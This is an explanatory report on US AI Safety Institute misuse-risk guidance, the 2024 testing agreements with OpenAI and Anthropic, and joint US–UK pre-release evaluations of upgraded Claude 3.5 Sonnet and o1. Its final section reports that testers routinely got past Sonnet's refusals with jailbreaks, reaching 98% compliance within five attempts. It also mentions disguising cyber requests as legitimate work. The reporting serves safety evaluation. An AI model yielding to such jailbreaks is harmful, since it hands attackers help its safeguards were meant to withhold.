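Schuett and colleagues also doubted the numbers but suggested a different solution. They thought developers should set capability thresholds in advance, because estimates of harm were too unreliable for release decisions to rest on whether they exceeded a limit. For example, a company might decide that if a model can help novices complete a particular dangerous laboratory task, it will not release the model without strict controls on access. The company would still use estimates of harm to help choose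 the threshold, but it would base the release decision on the model's capabilities, which it could test more reliably.

The GovAI researchers also recommended safety cases for models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, the same figure as in the executive order's reporting rule, and lighter practices for smaller models. They wanted companies to report estimated misuse risks directly to the government, and to report near misses as well as actual incidents. They also asked for advice on monitoring AI agents, which carry out tasks with little human instruction. An agent's written outputs alone may not reveal misuse, so a developer might also need to monitor what the agent does to its surroundings.

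The institute accepted some of their smaller suggestions. The second draft mentions physical security, allows both qualitative and quantitative risk assessments, and suggests that transparency reports follow existing international commitments. But it has no practice on safety cases and no 10²⁶ threshold. Instead, the institute said the practices might vary with a developer's size and resources, which is a different principle because a small company can build a dangerous model.

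EPIC wanted strong incentives and accountability mechanisms so that companies would follow the guidance faithfully. NIST could not create penalties, but the first draft had recommended outside scrutiny in its practice on independent recipients of information. The institute removed that recommendation from the second draft.

### The two drafts, clause by clause

| Subject | First draft, July 2024 | Second draft, January 2025 |
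|---|---|---|
| Acceptable risk (2.1) | Set a limit on the risk from each threat profile | Match dangerous capabilities to the safeguards they require |
| Development (3.2) | Before building a more dangerous model, compare the risk from theft with the limit; adjust or halt development if it is too high | Build a model that depends on secrecy only if the risk of theft is under control; adjust or halt development on learning that the risk has risen |
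| Red teams (4.2) | Rely on outside experts who are meaningfully independent | Choose a team for its ability to succeed, considering expertise, independence, range of views and conflicts of interest |
| Release (5.3) | If the risk is not under control, modify, delay or cancel the release | If the risk is not under control, modify or delay the release |
| Disclosure (7.2) | Inform independent recipients who can hold the developer to account | Share information with other developers, deployers and others in the supply chain, as appropriate |
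| Last resort (Appendix B) | Change the development plan, or do not develop the model at all | Change the development plan, if necessary by delaying development |

The change to Practice 2.1 matters most, because other practices depended on the limit. In the earlier example, the developer had to name a figure of $10 million a year, and a reviewer could then check its decisions against it. Under the second draft, the developer would instead describe its safeguards and explain why they were adequate. The U.S. AI Safety Institute no longer asked the developer to define a threshold for each threat, but it still referred to a developer's "risk tolerances" and suggested that the records for a release include the reasons for thinking the risk was within them.

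This resembles the proposal from Schuett and colleagues, who wanted developers to commit in advance not to release a model if it crossed a capability threshold and lacked adequate safeguards. The second draft links capabilities to safeguards but omits an important part of that proposal, the fixed threshold. The institute accepted the argument against relying on uncertain estimates of harm, but it did not replace the old limit with an equally firm one.

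The margin of safety changed in a similar way. The second draft treats it as an allowance for the difference between the estimated risk and the real risk after release, instead of measuring it against the developer's limit, so a developer can leave a margin without stating a limit.

Removing the word "canceled" has limited practical effect, because a developer can delay a release indefinitely and no one could have forced it to cancel. Together with the change in Appendix B, though, the removal shows a consistent preference for postponing a dangerous model over abandoning it. The second draft also keeps the provision on halting development but weakens its trigger. The provision now depends on the developer becoming aware of a greater risk, rather than on a comparison before each more dangerous model.

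The change to Practice 7.2 weakens accountability. Under the first draft, recipients had to be free to publish a company's failings. Another developer or a business customer might have little reason to do that, and may depend on the company for access to its models. The stated purpose also changed from promoting accountability to advancing the science of AI safety. The second draft encourages outside evaluators and auditors to hold developers to account, but does not tell developers to give them this information.

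Some recommendations became stricter. If a red team works on a safe substitute for a dangerous task, the substitute should now be at least as easy as the real task, so that failing at it suggests the team would fail at the real one too. Developers should test capabilities during training as well as afterwards, and try to get the best performance out of a model by adjusting its prompts, giving it software tools or training it further. They should also share the results of post-release evaluations.

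Stanford HAI called the first draft's request for reproducible descriptions too vague, noting that only three of 14 major developers had externally reproducible evaluations of intentional harm. It said a description should cover data collection, preprocessing, prompts, inference parameters (the settings used to run the model) and evaluator models (the models that grade the answers). The second draft gives the same five examples in the same order, which is the clearest sign that a single comment influenced the revision.

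Such details can greatly change the result. Stanford HAI cited a study in which reformatting the prompts changed a language model's accuracy by up to 76 percentage points. Stanford HAI also wanted developers to release evaluation code and other materials where possible, since a description alone is often not enough to repeat a test. The institute did not add that recommendation.

### Marginal risk and the choice of baseline

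Several commenters, including the U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2024), SIIA, TechFreedom and the AI Alliance, wanted NIST to make marginal risk (what a model adds to the tools attackers already have) its standard. They cited a report on open-weight models from the National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), another Commerce Department agency, published on July 30, 2024, four days after the first draft. The report recommended against restricting open weights at that time, and used marginal risk to avoid treating open models more strictly than other technologies with a similar balance of benefits and risks.

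The U.S. AI Safety Institute's first draft had already used the idea, but the second draft applied it throughout. The choice of comparison, or baseline, can greatly affect the result.

Suppose, using invented figures, that 1,000 people a year attempt a certain kind of fraud. For simplicity, the number of attempts stays the same whatever tools are available. With search engines and ordinary software, 2% would succeed, or 20 people. AI models already on the market raise that to 5%, or 50 people, and a new model would raise it to 6%, or 60.

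The new model is associated with 40 more frauds a year than there would be with no AI models, but only 10 more than there would be with just the models already available. A developer estimating the effect of withholding this model should use 10, because criminals would still have the others, while a government measuring how much AI has increased fraud overall should use 40.

The institute told developers to count existing models in the baseline. The argument for this is that a rule ignoring them could block a new model while doing almost nothing to reduce harm, and would favour whichever company released its model first.

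The drawback is that small increases accumulate. If five companies each release a model that adds 10 frauds, the total rises from 50 to 100, yet each can truthfully call its own contribution small. Each release also becomes part of the next company's baseline. If the first company is careless, the second can release an equally dangerous model and report a marginal risk of zero. A developer could guard against this by reporting two comparisons, one with existing models and one with a fixed baseline from before such models existed. The institute did not ask for both, though it told developers to update their estimates as the wider world became more or less vulnerable.

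Safeguards also affect the comparison, because two models with identical test scores can have very different marginal risks. An existing model may be as capable as a new one but refuse most criminal requests, while the new model's weights are free to download. The baseline should then be the help that criminals can actually get from the existing model, which may be much less than its scores suggest.

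TechFreedom wanted NIST to compare marginal benefits as well as marginal risks. Under the second draft, developers should consider the costs and benefits of their planned safeguards, and may change them if they come to expect more benefit from the model. The institute gave no method for weighing, say, faster medical research against a small rise in the chance of a biological attack.

### The new appendices on measurement, biology and cyberattacks

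The most substantial additions were three appendices totaling more than 30 pages, about twice the length of the objectives and practices. They partly met SIIA's request for technical guidance. The institute warned that some section numbers and cross-references in two of the appendices might not match the main text, which suggests that it published the draft before it had finished making the parts consistent.

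Appendix C is a guide to different kinds of test, sorted by where the test takes place, who or what grades it, how much a person helps the model, and how closely the task resembles real misuse. The tests range from written questions with known answers to experiments in which people follow the model's advice in a laboratory. The appendix also separates tests that show what a model could do in the real world from tests that only show whether it is better than another model or a human expert. This distinction helps readers of system cards, because a high exam score may show that one model is better than another without showing that either could help an attacker.

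In Appendix D, on chemical and biological weapons, the U.S. AI Safety Institute advised developers to consider which obstacles a model might remove for a particular kind of attacker. Some obstacles are technical, such as a lack of laboratory experience. Others are operational, such as passing a supplier's checks to get equipment, or motivational, such as a belief that the project is too difficult to attempt.

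The appendix describes four main types of evaluation: automated question sets, tests of the model's help with specific tasks, expert assessments, and uplift studies. An uplift study compares people who have the model's help with people who don't. The institute thought that well-designed uplift studies generally gave more reliable evidence than expert opinion. A study needs enough participants to rule out a worrying effect, and their skills should match those of the attackers in question. The researchers should also stop the two groups from sharing information and look closely at the best performers, because a few people who improve greatly could be dangerous even if the average gain is small.

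The institute qualified the main text here in two ways. It said that tests simpler than the real task were often of limited use in biology, since leading models already matched human experts on many of them. The simpler first round of testing in Objective 4 would therefore seldom clear a leading model. It also told developers to err on the side of caution when evaluations conflict, and to avoid wrongly concluding that a model lacks a dangerous capability. MIRI took a similar view of uncertainty, but the institute applied it only to biology.

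The appendix suggests different levels of access as a safeguard. A developer might check the identity of people who use a model for general scientific work, and also confirm that they belong to a recognised institution before allowing more sensitive laboratory help. The developer would put much tighter restrictions on capabilities with almost no legitimate use, such as advice on spreading a dangerous agent.

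Appendix E covers cyberattacks, which evaluators can often measure more directly by building a realistic computer network and letting the model attack it. A common alternative is a capture-the-flag challenge, a puzzle in which the player breaks into a deliberately vulnerable system to find a hidden piece of text. These puzzles are smaller and simpler than real systems, and they are designed to be solvable. The institute therefore considered them useful for comparing models, but not for directly estimating how well a model would find flaws in real software.

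The appendix lists three ways a model could increase harm. Automation lets each attacker attempt more attacks, attainment makes each attempt more likely to succeed, and accessibility brings in more attackers. These effects multiply, so if a model increased attempts per attacker by 25%, the success rate by 10% and the number of attackers by 20%, successful attacks would rise by 65% (1.25 × 1.1 × 1.2 = 1.65). This assumes that the effects are independent, which they may not be, because new attackers are likely to be less skilled than existing ones.

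The institute acknowledged that cyber misuse is difficult to block. A criminal can present a phishing message as an ordinary business email, or ask for help finding flaws in code while claiming to be the programmer who wants to fix them. A filter strict enough to stop every such request would also stop legitimate work. One option is to give trusted defenders access to a powerful model first, so they can find and repair flaws before attackers get the model. But many organisations are slow to install repairs, and some old systems can no longer receive them.

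### What happened to the draft

The institute published the second draft five days before President Trump took office and revoked Executive Order 14110. The institute had cited that order as a basis for the guidance, but it had also cited the National AI Initiative Act and the October 2024 memorandum, so the guidance did not depend on the order alone. NIST updated its announcement on February 4, two weeks after the revocation, and still gave March 15, 2025 as the deadline for comments.

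The guidance was still a draft when the second round of comments closed. NIST's separate draft of January 2026 covers automated benchmark evaluations, which are only one of the methods in Objective 4. That draft could replace a small part of the misuse guidance, but not the recommendations on model theft or release decisions.

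## What did the August 2024 agreements commit each side to?

OpenAI and Anthropic agreed to give US AISI access to their major new models, and the institute planned to suggest ways to make them safer. Little else about the terms is public because NIST did not publish the two memoranda of understanding. Most of what outsiders know comes from a short press release and the companies' statements about the agreements.

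### What NIST announced

Each company signed its own memorandum. According to NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Signs Agreements Regarding AI Safety Research*, the institute would have access to the companies' models before and after release, and would work with the companies on research into evaluating the models' capabilities and risks and reducing those risks. NIST expected this work to cover "a range of risk areas" but did not list them.

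US AISI also planned to suggest safety improvements to both companies, working closely with UK AISI. The two governments had agreed on April 1, 2024 to work together on AI safety, in a memorandum that the UK government's *Collaboration on the safety of AI* (2024) summarises. UK AISI then tested Claude 3.5 Sonnet before Anthropic released it in June and shared the results with US AISI, according to FedScoop's *OpenAI, Anthropic enter AI agreements with US AI Safety Institute*. US AISI had those results two months before it announced its agreement with Anthropic.

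The agreements went further than the voluntary AI safety commitments that 16 companies had made to the Biden administration, because the government could now review the models itself, as FedScoop pointed out. At the start of August, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had described an agreement to give the institute early access to "our next foundation model", as *OpenAI Open to Federal Safety Testing* reported. The final version was broader and covered major new models in general.

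Under the public terms, the companies' main obligation was to give the institute access to their models. NIST did not say that they had agreed to follow the institute's advice, respond to it or wait for it before releasing a model. The institute did not promise to finish its tests by any particular time.

### The unpublished terms

On the day of the announcement, a NIST spokesperson declined to share the memoranda because of "commercial sensitivities", according to Nextgov/FCW's *OpenAI, Anthropic to collab with NIST on AI safety testing* (2024). No copy appears to have become public since. The government has renegotiated both agreements, so the 2024 versions, which governed the first tests, are now mainly of historical interest.

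Protect Democracy Project's *Freedom of Information Act Request for Records Relating to Federal Oversight* (2026) sought records about a later arrangement, a voluntary White House framework for reviewing advanced models before release. The administration declined to produce key documents even after the nonprofit had sued and reached an agreement with it, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*. A request for the 2024 memoranda might meet the same resistance. However, the law requires agencies to release whatever they can reasonably separate from exempt material, so commercial sensitivity would not necessarily justify withholding a whole document.

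The British government was more open about a later agreement, which it published in full view as the *Memorandum of Understanding between UK and OpenAI on AI opportunities*. The memorandum states that it is voluntary and not legally binding. It covers broad cooperation and probably contains fewer commercial secrets than an agreement about testing unreleased models. Even so, its publication shows that OpenAI and a government can make the general terms of a partnership public.

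Without the American texts, several important points remain unknown:

- **Which models counted as major.** The term might exclude an upgrade to an existing model, a smaller and cheaper model, or one that a company used only internally.
- **How long the institute had before release.** A few days might be enough for automated tests, but not for the kind that takes experts weeks.
- **How deep the access went.** Evaluators might have had the same access as a paying customer, a version without safeguards, or the weights themselves. By May 2026 developers frequently supplied versions with safeguards reduced or removed, according to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*, but the 2024 agreements may not have provided for this.
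- **Who could see and publish the results.** A company might have had the right to remove trade secrets from a report, or to stop the institute from publishing one at all.
- **What would happen after a worrying result.** NIST did not say how serious a finding had to be before anyone needed to act on it.
- **How long the agreements lasted**, and whether either side could withdraw.

These details could determine whether the testing is a serious inspection or a formality. NIST's announcement would fit an agreement that gives the institute a model without safeguards two months before release and lets it publish whatever it finds. It would also fit one that gives the institute ordinary customer access three days before release and requires the company's approval to publish.

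Stephanie Haven's *The US Government's AI Safety Gambit* (2024) described a related choice about feedback. Requiring the companies to discuss the work with evaluators throughout would make the assessments better and more thorough than if they only had to hand over their models, but it would disrupt their schedules more and take more of both sides' time and money. Haven noted that Jack Clark, Anthropic's co-founder and head of policy, had told Politico in April 2024 that testing before release was "a nice idea, but very difficult to implement".

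### How the agreements differed from a licence

Jackson (2024), in *OpenAI and Anthropic Sign Deals With U.S. AI Safety Institute*, described the memoranda as "non-legally binding", which is usual for documents of this type. A memorandum can still contain a binding clause, for example on confidentiality, and only the full texts would show whether these did. NIST did not announce a licensing system, in which an agency can refuse, set conditions on or later withdraw permission to sell a product, and selling without permission is illegal.

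The public terms did not stop a company from releasing a model immediately after an alarming test result, releasing it before the institute had finished testing, or ending its cooperation altogether. NIST announced no penalty for any of these.

SB 1047, a California bill that legislators were considering at the time, would have legally required developers of the most expensive models to adopt safety and security protocols (plans for managing catastrophic risk) and be honest with the public about them. The computer scientists Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and Stuart Russell and the legal scholar Lawrence Lessig supported it as the "bare minimum for effective regulation". They pointed out that even this bill was not a licensing law, since companies would not need a government agency's permission to train a model (Bengio, Hinton and colleagues (2024), in *Letter to CA state leadership from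 Professors Bengio, Hinton, Lessig, & Russell*).

| | A typical licence | SB 1047, as amended in August 2024 | The agreements, as announced |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does a company need permission to release a model? | Yes | No | No |
| Can the government stop a release? | Yes, by refusing permission | The state attorney general could ask a court to intervene, even before any harm | No |
| Does a company face penalties for breaking the rules? | Yes | Yes | None announced |
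| Who checks? | The licensing agency | Private auditors | US AISI, with the company's consent |

The last row shows the only thing the agreements offered that SB 1047 did not emphasise, which was direct testing of the models by the institute's own staff. The bill relied on companies' plans and on auditors who checked whether companies met its requirements.

The agreements did not limit the government's powers under other laws. According to Protect Democracy Project, the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic in June 2026 to suspend worldwide access to two models within ninety minutes. The department cited its authority over exports, so it did not need a testing agreement that let it block models.

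The institute had no power to punish developers, so its influence under the 2024 agreements was informal. It could try to persuade the developer, or perhaps warn other agencies. It could also embarrass a company by publishing a bad result, but only if the memorandum allowed that. Publishing was potentially its strongest form of pressure, so it is particularly unfortunate that the memorandum's terms on publication are secret.

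### Did the companies want to head off state law?

The timing naturally raised this suspicion. The California Assembly passed SB 1047 on August 28, and the state Senate approved it on August 29, the same day NIST announced the agreements, leaving the decision to Governor Gavin Newsom. SC Media's *OpenAI, Anthropic to give model access to NIST's AI Safety Institute* reported that Altman welcomed OpenAI's agreement in a post on X that day and wrote that it was important for testing to happen "at the national level". Jackson read this as a sly dig at the California bill.

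OpenAI's conduct in the preceding week supports that reading. On August 21, OpenAI (2024) wrote to Scott Wiener, the state senator who had introduced SB 1047, to oppose the bill. The company argued that the federal government should regulate the most advanced models, because a "patchwork of state laws" would hold back innovation and states lacked the expertise to deal with threats such as biological weapons. It named US AISI among the federal bodies better suited to the task, and said it had endorsed a bill in Congress to support the institute. An agreement with the institute gave OpenAI a practical example of the federal approach it recommended.

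Senator Wiener replied that OpenAI's letter did not "criticise a single provision of the bill", according to Silicon Republic's *OpenAI says California AI safety bill will slow innovation* (2024). He was roughly right, since OpenAI objected mostly to a state making these rules at all. But OpenAI's position had a weakness, because it asked California to leave the matter to the federal government, which at the time offered only a voluntary agreement without penalties.

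This explanation fits Anthropic much less well. Also on August 21, Anthropic (2024) wrote to Newsom that the benefits of the amended SB 1047 "likely outweigh its costs", though it was not certain. It had earlier asked for changes that would weaken the bill's enforcement before any harm occurred, and got many of them. But a company trying to defeat the bill would have been very unlikely to send the governor that letter.

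Anthropic also thought the institute could help state regulation. It doubted that Congress would act in time, and suggested that California could use the institute's guidance on national security risks in its own rules. Anthropic expected that guidance to be based partly on the institute's work with the company. OpenAI and Anthropic drew nearly opposite conclusions from the institute's existence, a week before both announced agreements with it.

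Newsom vetoed SB 1047 in September 2024, but according to Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026), both partnerships were still running in May 2026. This suggests that the companies did not sign the agreements only to defeat the bill, because if they had, they would have had little reason to continue. The evidence is only moderate, since other states could pass similar laws and leaving a government programme might look bad.

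### Reputation

OpenAI also had a more immediate problem in the summer of 2024, as it faced public criticism over safety. Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, who led its team on controlling highly advanced AI, had resigned in May, and Leike complained publicly that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". In July the Washington Post reported that OpenAI's safety team had rushed its tests of the GPT-4o model. Senator Chuck Grassley cited that report in a letter to the company about its treatment of whistleblowers.

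Five members of the U.S. Senate (2024) wrote to OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, on July 22 with twelve questions about safety and employment practices, including whether the company would commit to letting government agencies test its next foundation model before release. Within weeks, Altman announced that OpenAI was working on an agreement to allow this. Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, listed the partnership with US AISI among the company's safety measures in a reply to the senators, according to VentureBeat's *Next OpenAI model will first undergo safety checks by U.S. government*.

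OpenAI clearly used the agreement to answer its critics, but their criticism may not have caused the agreement. Altman described talks that were already under way, and they may have begun before the senators sent their letter. The letter could still have made the company more eager to finish the talks and announce the result.

There is less evidence that Anthropic needed to repair its reputation, but it presented itself as unusually safety-conscious, and government testing was good publicity for that claim. Clark told Jackson that Anthropic was "setting new benchmarks for safe and trustworthy AI".

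### Government expertise and belief in testing

In March 2024, five months before the agreements, Anthropic argued for outside testing. Its *Third-party testing as a key ingredient of AI policy* (2024) described the company's own safety policy as insufficient because that policy relied on decisions by a single private company. Anthropic wanted broadly trusted tests that applied to every developer of leading models, and it said it would try out testing by government partners. It acted on this by cooperating with UK AISI on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, before SB 1047 reached its final votes.

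In the same document, Anthropic argued that only certain governments could effectively carry out some tests for national security threats, because those tests involve classified information.

This is a convincing reason to want help from the American government as a whole, but a weaker reason to want it from US AISI alone, a small office that was barely six months old. Haven also doubted that the institute could easily recruit top researchers, some of whom could earn nearly $1 million a year at private companies. Clark praised the institute's "wide expertise" in a statement on the day of the announcement, but NIST's press release did not mention any role for the other agencies that held much of the relevant knowledge.

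A company can agree to testing both because it believes in testing and because it benefits. Anthropic expected outside testing to become a legal requirement eventually, and it worried that a major accident would bring hasty and excessive regulation. A company with those expectations has good commercial reasons to help design the tests early. Kwon similarly told Jackson that OpenAI looked forward to working with the institute to "inform safety best practices and standards".

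There is less evidence that OpenAI signed because it believed in government testing. Altman said that the work would "push forward the science of AI evaluations", and OpenAI also had an understanding with the British government, but Haven could not establish in September 2024 whether OpenAI had ever let UK AISI test a model before release.

OpenAI's decision to sign fits best with a preference for federal over state oversight, strengthened by the need to answer its critics. Anthropic's fits best with its previously published views on testing, although those views also suited its interests. Both judgements rest almost entirely on what the companies chose to say in public. The terms of the memoranda would be better evidence, because a company that mainly wanted good publicity would have had little reason to accept long tests of a model without safeguards or to let the government publish the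 results.

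## What did the first government tests before release find?

In late 2024, US AISI and UK AISI jointly tested an upgraded version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, released on October 22, and OpenAI's o1, released on December 5. On most tests, both did about as well as models the public could already use. The exceptions were a few cryptography puzzles that only o1 solved. The testers got past Sonnet's safeguards most of the time. Both companies received initial findings before release, and NIST published the results afterward in *Pre-Deployment Evaluation of Anthropic’s Upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet* (November 19) and *Pre-Deployment Evaluation of OpenAI's o1 Model* (December 18).

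### How the institutes ran the tests

Each institute ran its own tests, and the two worked together on methods and on interpreting the results. In their technical report on Sonnet, US AISI and UK AISI described four steps, all within a limited period of access before release:

1. Staff ran trial versions of the tests on a set of development tasks, then read through the results for faults that might be holding the model back.
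2. They repaired the prompts and the software environment.
3. They ran the full set of tests.
4. They reviewed the results, fixed a few remaining bugs and wrote up their findings.

The trial runs matter because a model can fail a task because of a problem that a real attacker would fix, such as a command in the wrong format. Faults remained with o1 even after the first full run. According to US AISI and UK AISI (2024), staff went back to the development tasks, made more repairs and then ran everything again.

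The institutes did not say how many days they had for testing, but TIME's *Inside the U.K.'s Bold Experiment in AI Safety* (2025) describes the British testers' access to the models. The British government asked the companies for their model weights but dropped the request when they resisted. Its testers instead connected to models on the companies' own servers. The companies agreed not to keep logs of the tests, and the testers agreed not to type in classified information. For dangerous subjects, the testers used proxy tasks, such as asking about a harmless virus instead of a dangerous one. US AISI may have had different terms.

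### Agents, attempts and scores

In many of the tests the model worked as an agent, taking a series of actions on a computer. A simple program ran it in a loop:

1. The program sends the model a description of the task, a list of the available tools and a record of everything that has happened so far.
2. The model replies with a proposed action, usually after some written reasoning.
3. The program turns the reply into a command, runs it on an isolated virtual machine and adds the result to the record.

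The loop repeated until the model finished the task or ran out of steps. The tools included a command line, a Python interpreter, a file editor and, for the cyber tasks, software for taking apart compiled programs.

For tasks where success is easy to check, the institutes used a score called Pass@N, the share of tasks that the model completes at least once in N attempts. A model that solves a puzzle on one attempt out of ten gets full credit for it under Pass@10, but only a tenth under Pass@1, the average success rate of single attempts. Pass@10 is appropriate when an attacker can see whether an attempt has worked and try again, but it overstates the model's ability to carry out attacks where the first failure would alert the victim.

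For comparison, the institutes also ran the same tests on the June version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet (the "old Sonnet" below) and on OpenAI's GPT-4o and o1-preview, an early version of o1 released in September. They added the upgraded Sonnet to these reference models for the o1 evaluation.

### What the tests consisted of

US AISI's cyber test was Cybench, a public set of 40 capture-the-flag challenges from professional-level hacking competitions. Each challenge comes with the time the fastest human team took to solve it, from two minutes to almost 25 hours. The model had ten attempts at each challenge, with up to 100 messages per attempt.

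UK AISI used 47 challenges of the same general type. It took 15 from a public competition and had experts write the other 32 privately, so models were less likely to have seen those answers in training. Expert reviewers rated each challenge by the skill it required. A "technical non-expert" might be a software engineer who knows little about security, an "apprentice" has one to three years of professional experience, and a "practitioner" has three to ten. Most challenges were at the lowest two levels.

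To test AI development, US AISI used nine tasks from MLAgentBench, a public benchmark in which an agent has to make a machine-learning model more accurate or faster. One task is to train a program to recognise sea creatures in underwater photographs. A score of 0% means no improvement on the starting point, and 100% generally means matching the best human result. The institutes tested AI development because a model that can't carry out a cyberattack itself might still help someone build a model that can. UK AISI used its own software, machine-learning and general reasoning tasks, which took human experts between five minutes and 20 hours.

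US AISI's biology test was LAB-Bench, a public set of multiple-choice questions about practical laboratory research. UK AISI also tested both models on biology but withheld its findings.

### The main results

| Test | Upgraded Sonnet | Best reference model | o1 | Best reference model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US cyber, 40 tasks (Pass@10) | 32.5% | 35% | 45% | 35% |
| UK cyber, non-expert level (Pass@10) | 90% | 82% | 79% | 90% |
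| UK cyber, apprentice level (Pass@10) | 36% | 29% | 36% | 46% |
| US machine learning (average score) | 57% | 48% | 48% | 49% |
| UK software engineering (success rate) | 66% | 64% | 50% | 67% |
| UK machine learning (success rate) | 5% | 0% | 2% | 2% |
| UK general reasoning (success rate) | 47% | 35% | 57% | 58% |

The sources give conflicting values for two of these figures. For the Sonnet evaluation, the institutes gave the best reference score in US machine learning as 48%, but their detailed results put it at 46%. For o1, the technical report's opening summary gives the model's score on the UK apprentice tasks as 46%, while the body of the report and NIST's web page give 36%. The table follows the web page. The report also lists 13 apprentice tasks, and no whole number of tasks out of 13 comes to 36%.

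The cyber results were fairly consistent, with the late-2024 models solving most of the easy challenges and few of the harder ones. On Cybench, no model in either evaluation solved any of the 16 challenges that had taken the fastest human team more than 75 minutes.

UK AISI also tested whether a human could help Sonnet when it failed. On three of the harder challenges, a tester gave it hints or stepped in when it went off course. In one, Sonnet consistently found two of the three weaknesses it needed but could not complete the central step even with extra hints. In another, it made a correct plan but could not carry it out. This evidence is useful because criminals would not leave a model to work alone. Although it covers only three challenges, it suggests that Sonnet's failures on them were not just a matter of missing one clue.

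In machine learning, o1's typical attempt was no better than those of the best reference models, but its best attempt out of ten scored 81% on average, compared with 78% for o1-preview and 73% for the upgraded Sonnet. The best attempt matters because someone using a model to improve software would run it several times and keep the best version. However, the differences are small compared with the margins of error.

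### How much a gap of a few points means

On Cybench, Sonnet solved 13 of the 40 challenges and the best reference model solved 14. The institutes treated the 40 challenges as a sample of the similar ones that they might have used instead. The standard error estimates how much a score would typically vary from one such sample to another. For a success rate p on n tasks it is roughly:

√(p × (1 − p) ÷ n) = √(0.325 × 0.675 ÷ 40) ≈ 0.074

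The standard error is 7.4 percentage points, and one challenge is worth only 2.5, so the gap between 13 and 14 is almost no evidence of which model is better at hacking. For the score of 13, a range of two standard errors either side, which is close to a 95% confidence interval, runs from about 18% to 47%. The charts in both reports showed only one standard error either side, which makes the results look more precise to a reader who expects the wider range. NIST used 95% intervals in a later evaluation of the Chinese model Kimi K3.

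The tests gave reasonable, though not conclusive, evidence that o1 was better than the reference models at challenges like these. It solved 18 of the 40 challenges, four more than either of the best reference models. The institutes put the standard errors at 8.0 points for o1 and 7.6 for the others, so judged by those alone, the 10-point gap could be due to chance. But all the models attempted the same challenges, and comparing them challenge by challenge removes the variation that comes from some sets being harder than others. o1 solved every challenge that any reference model solved, plus four that the upgraded Sonnet did not. If those two models were equally good, o1 would win all four of the challenges on which they differed about one time in 16.

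The advantage was also narrow. o1 solved only three challenges that no other model did, all in cryptography. It solved one on all ten attempts, another on three and the third on one. Pass@10 counts these equally, but only the first shows an ability that an attacker could rely on.

The UK apprentice results are even weaker evidence of a difference between the models, because UK AISI tested Sonnet on only 14 challenges at this level. The upgraded model solved five (36%) and the old one solved four (29%).

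### Why the same model scored differently a month later

The institutes published two sets of scores for the upgraded Sonnet because it was the subject of the first evaluation and a reference model in the second. The older version also appears in both evaluations.

| Test | Model | Sonnet evaluation | o1 evaluation |
|---|---|---|---|
| US cyber (Pass@10) | Upgraded Sonnet | 32.5% | 35% |
| UK cyber, apprentice level (Pass@10) | Upgraded Sonnet | 36% | 46% |
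| UK software engineering | Upgraded Sonnet | 66% | 67% |
| US machine learning | Upgraded Sonnet | 57% | 49% |
| US machine learning | Old Sonnet | 46% | 30% |

Most of the changes in the UK reference scores came from UK AISI's choice of comparison models. For the Sonnet evaluation, it compared the model only with the old Sonnet and GPT-4o. For o1, it added the stronger upgraded Sonnet and o1-preview. The best reference score in general reasoning rose from 35%, set by GPT-4o, to 58%, set by o1-preview. Comparing only the gaps in the main results is misleading because o1 had a much higher score to beat than Sonnet did.

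The tasks also changed. UK AISI added three families of tasks to its software and reasoning collection, including one on spotting mistakes in other agents' work, and enlarged some existing ones. The number of apprentice cyber challenges fell from 14 to 13, but this alone can't account for Sonnet's rise from 36% to 46%. Sonnet had solved five of the original 14, so dropping one it had failed would have raised its score only to 38%. It must also have solved at least one challenge that it had not solved before.

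The machine-learning scores are the most troubling, because the old Sonnet's score fell 16 points even though the model was the same. US AISI had changed the test, allowing ten attempts per task instead of five and letting each attempt last up to 100 messages or two hours of computing, instead of 60 messages. The detailed results also cover only eight tasks, leaving out one on predicting house prices. Without that task, the old Sonnet's average in the earlier results is still 44%, so the omission explains only about two points of the fall. The largest drop was on a task about making a language model run faster, where the old Sonnet went from 47% to 3%.

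The 16-point change from a new set-up and new runs is larger than the 9-point lead that NIST's summary reported for the upgraded Sonnet on this test. The institutes warned that their error bars left out the effect of agent design. They were also studying the wider problem with Singapore's institute. Between October and November 2024, the three institutes ran the same three benchmarks on Meta's Llama 3.1 model and recorded every choice about settings and prompts, according to NIST. Scores in the two evaluations are best compared only with others from the same evaluation, since only those models were given the same test under the same conditions.

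### Biology and the effect of tools

US AISI gave the models five of LAB-Bench's eight question sets, more than 1,100 questions in all, and compared their accuracy with that of PhD-level experts. The upgraded Sonnet was clearly worse than the experts on three sets, which covered planning DNA cloning, troubleshooting laboratory procedures and reading scientific figures. It matched them on reading tables. It did slightly better than the experts on questions about DNA and protein sequences, but only with software tools.

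The tools were a Python interpreter and free packages for handling biological sequences. The human experts had been allowed to use outside tools on the sequence and cloning questions, so giving some to the model made the comparison fairer. It also made the test more realistic, because anyone using a model for this work could install the same packages. Tools significantly improved Sonnet's accuracy on sequences and had no clear effect on cloning. Without them, an evaluator would have concluded that the model was below expert level at both.

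o1 with tools approached the experts on sequences without quite reaching them. On the 33 cloning questions a different change had more effect. When US AISI asked each question 20 times and took the most common answer, o1 matched the experts. This costs more computing but needs no biological skill from the user.

For o1, US AISI also rewrote 200 of the sequence questions so that the model had to produce an answer instead of choosing one. Scores generally fell, which suggests that models had benefited from eliminating wrong options. Many of the wrong answers were off by only one, such as 380 where the correct length was 379. These answers fail under strict marking, even though the model had clearly understood most of the problem.

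None of these questions concerned weapons. The institute wrote that, without better tests and laboratory studies, it was uncertain how o1's biological abilities would translate into real risk. The uplift studies it recommended in the second draft of its guidance might have helped, but it had not run one for either model.

### Sonnet's safeguards

The Sonnet evaluation also tested how well the model refused harmful requests when testers tried to get around its safeguards. US AISI used public jailbreaks, and in most cases the model gave answers it should have withheld. UK AISI used both public and private jailbreaks and found that it could routinely circumvent the safeguards. One known method, which UK AISI had not adapted to the upgraded model, got the model to comply with 78% of the harmful requests in a public test set on the first attempt and 98% within five attempts.

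A jailbreak that makes a model comply may also make its answers worse, which would reduce the danger. UK AISI checked for this by applying the same jailbreak method to difficult but harmless science questions. Accuracy fell only from 60.6% to 60.1%.

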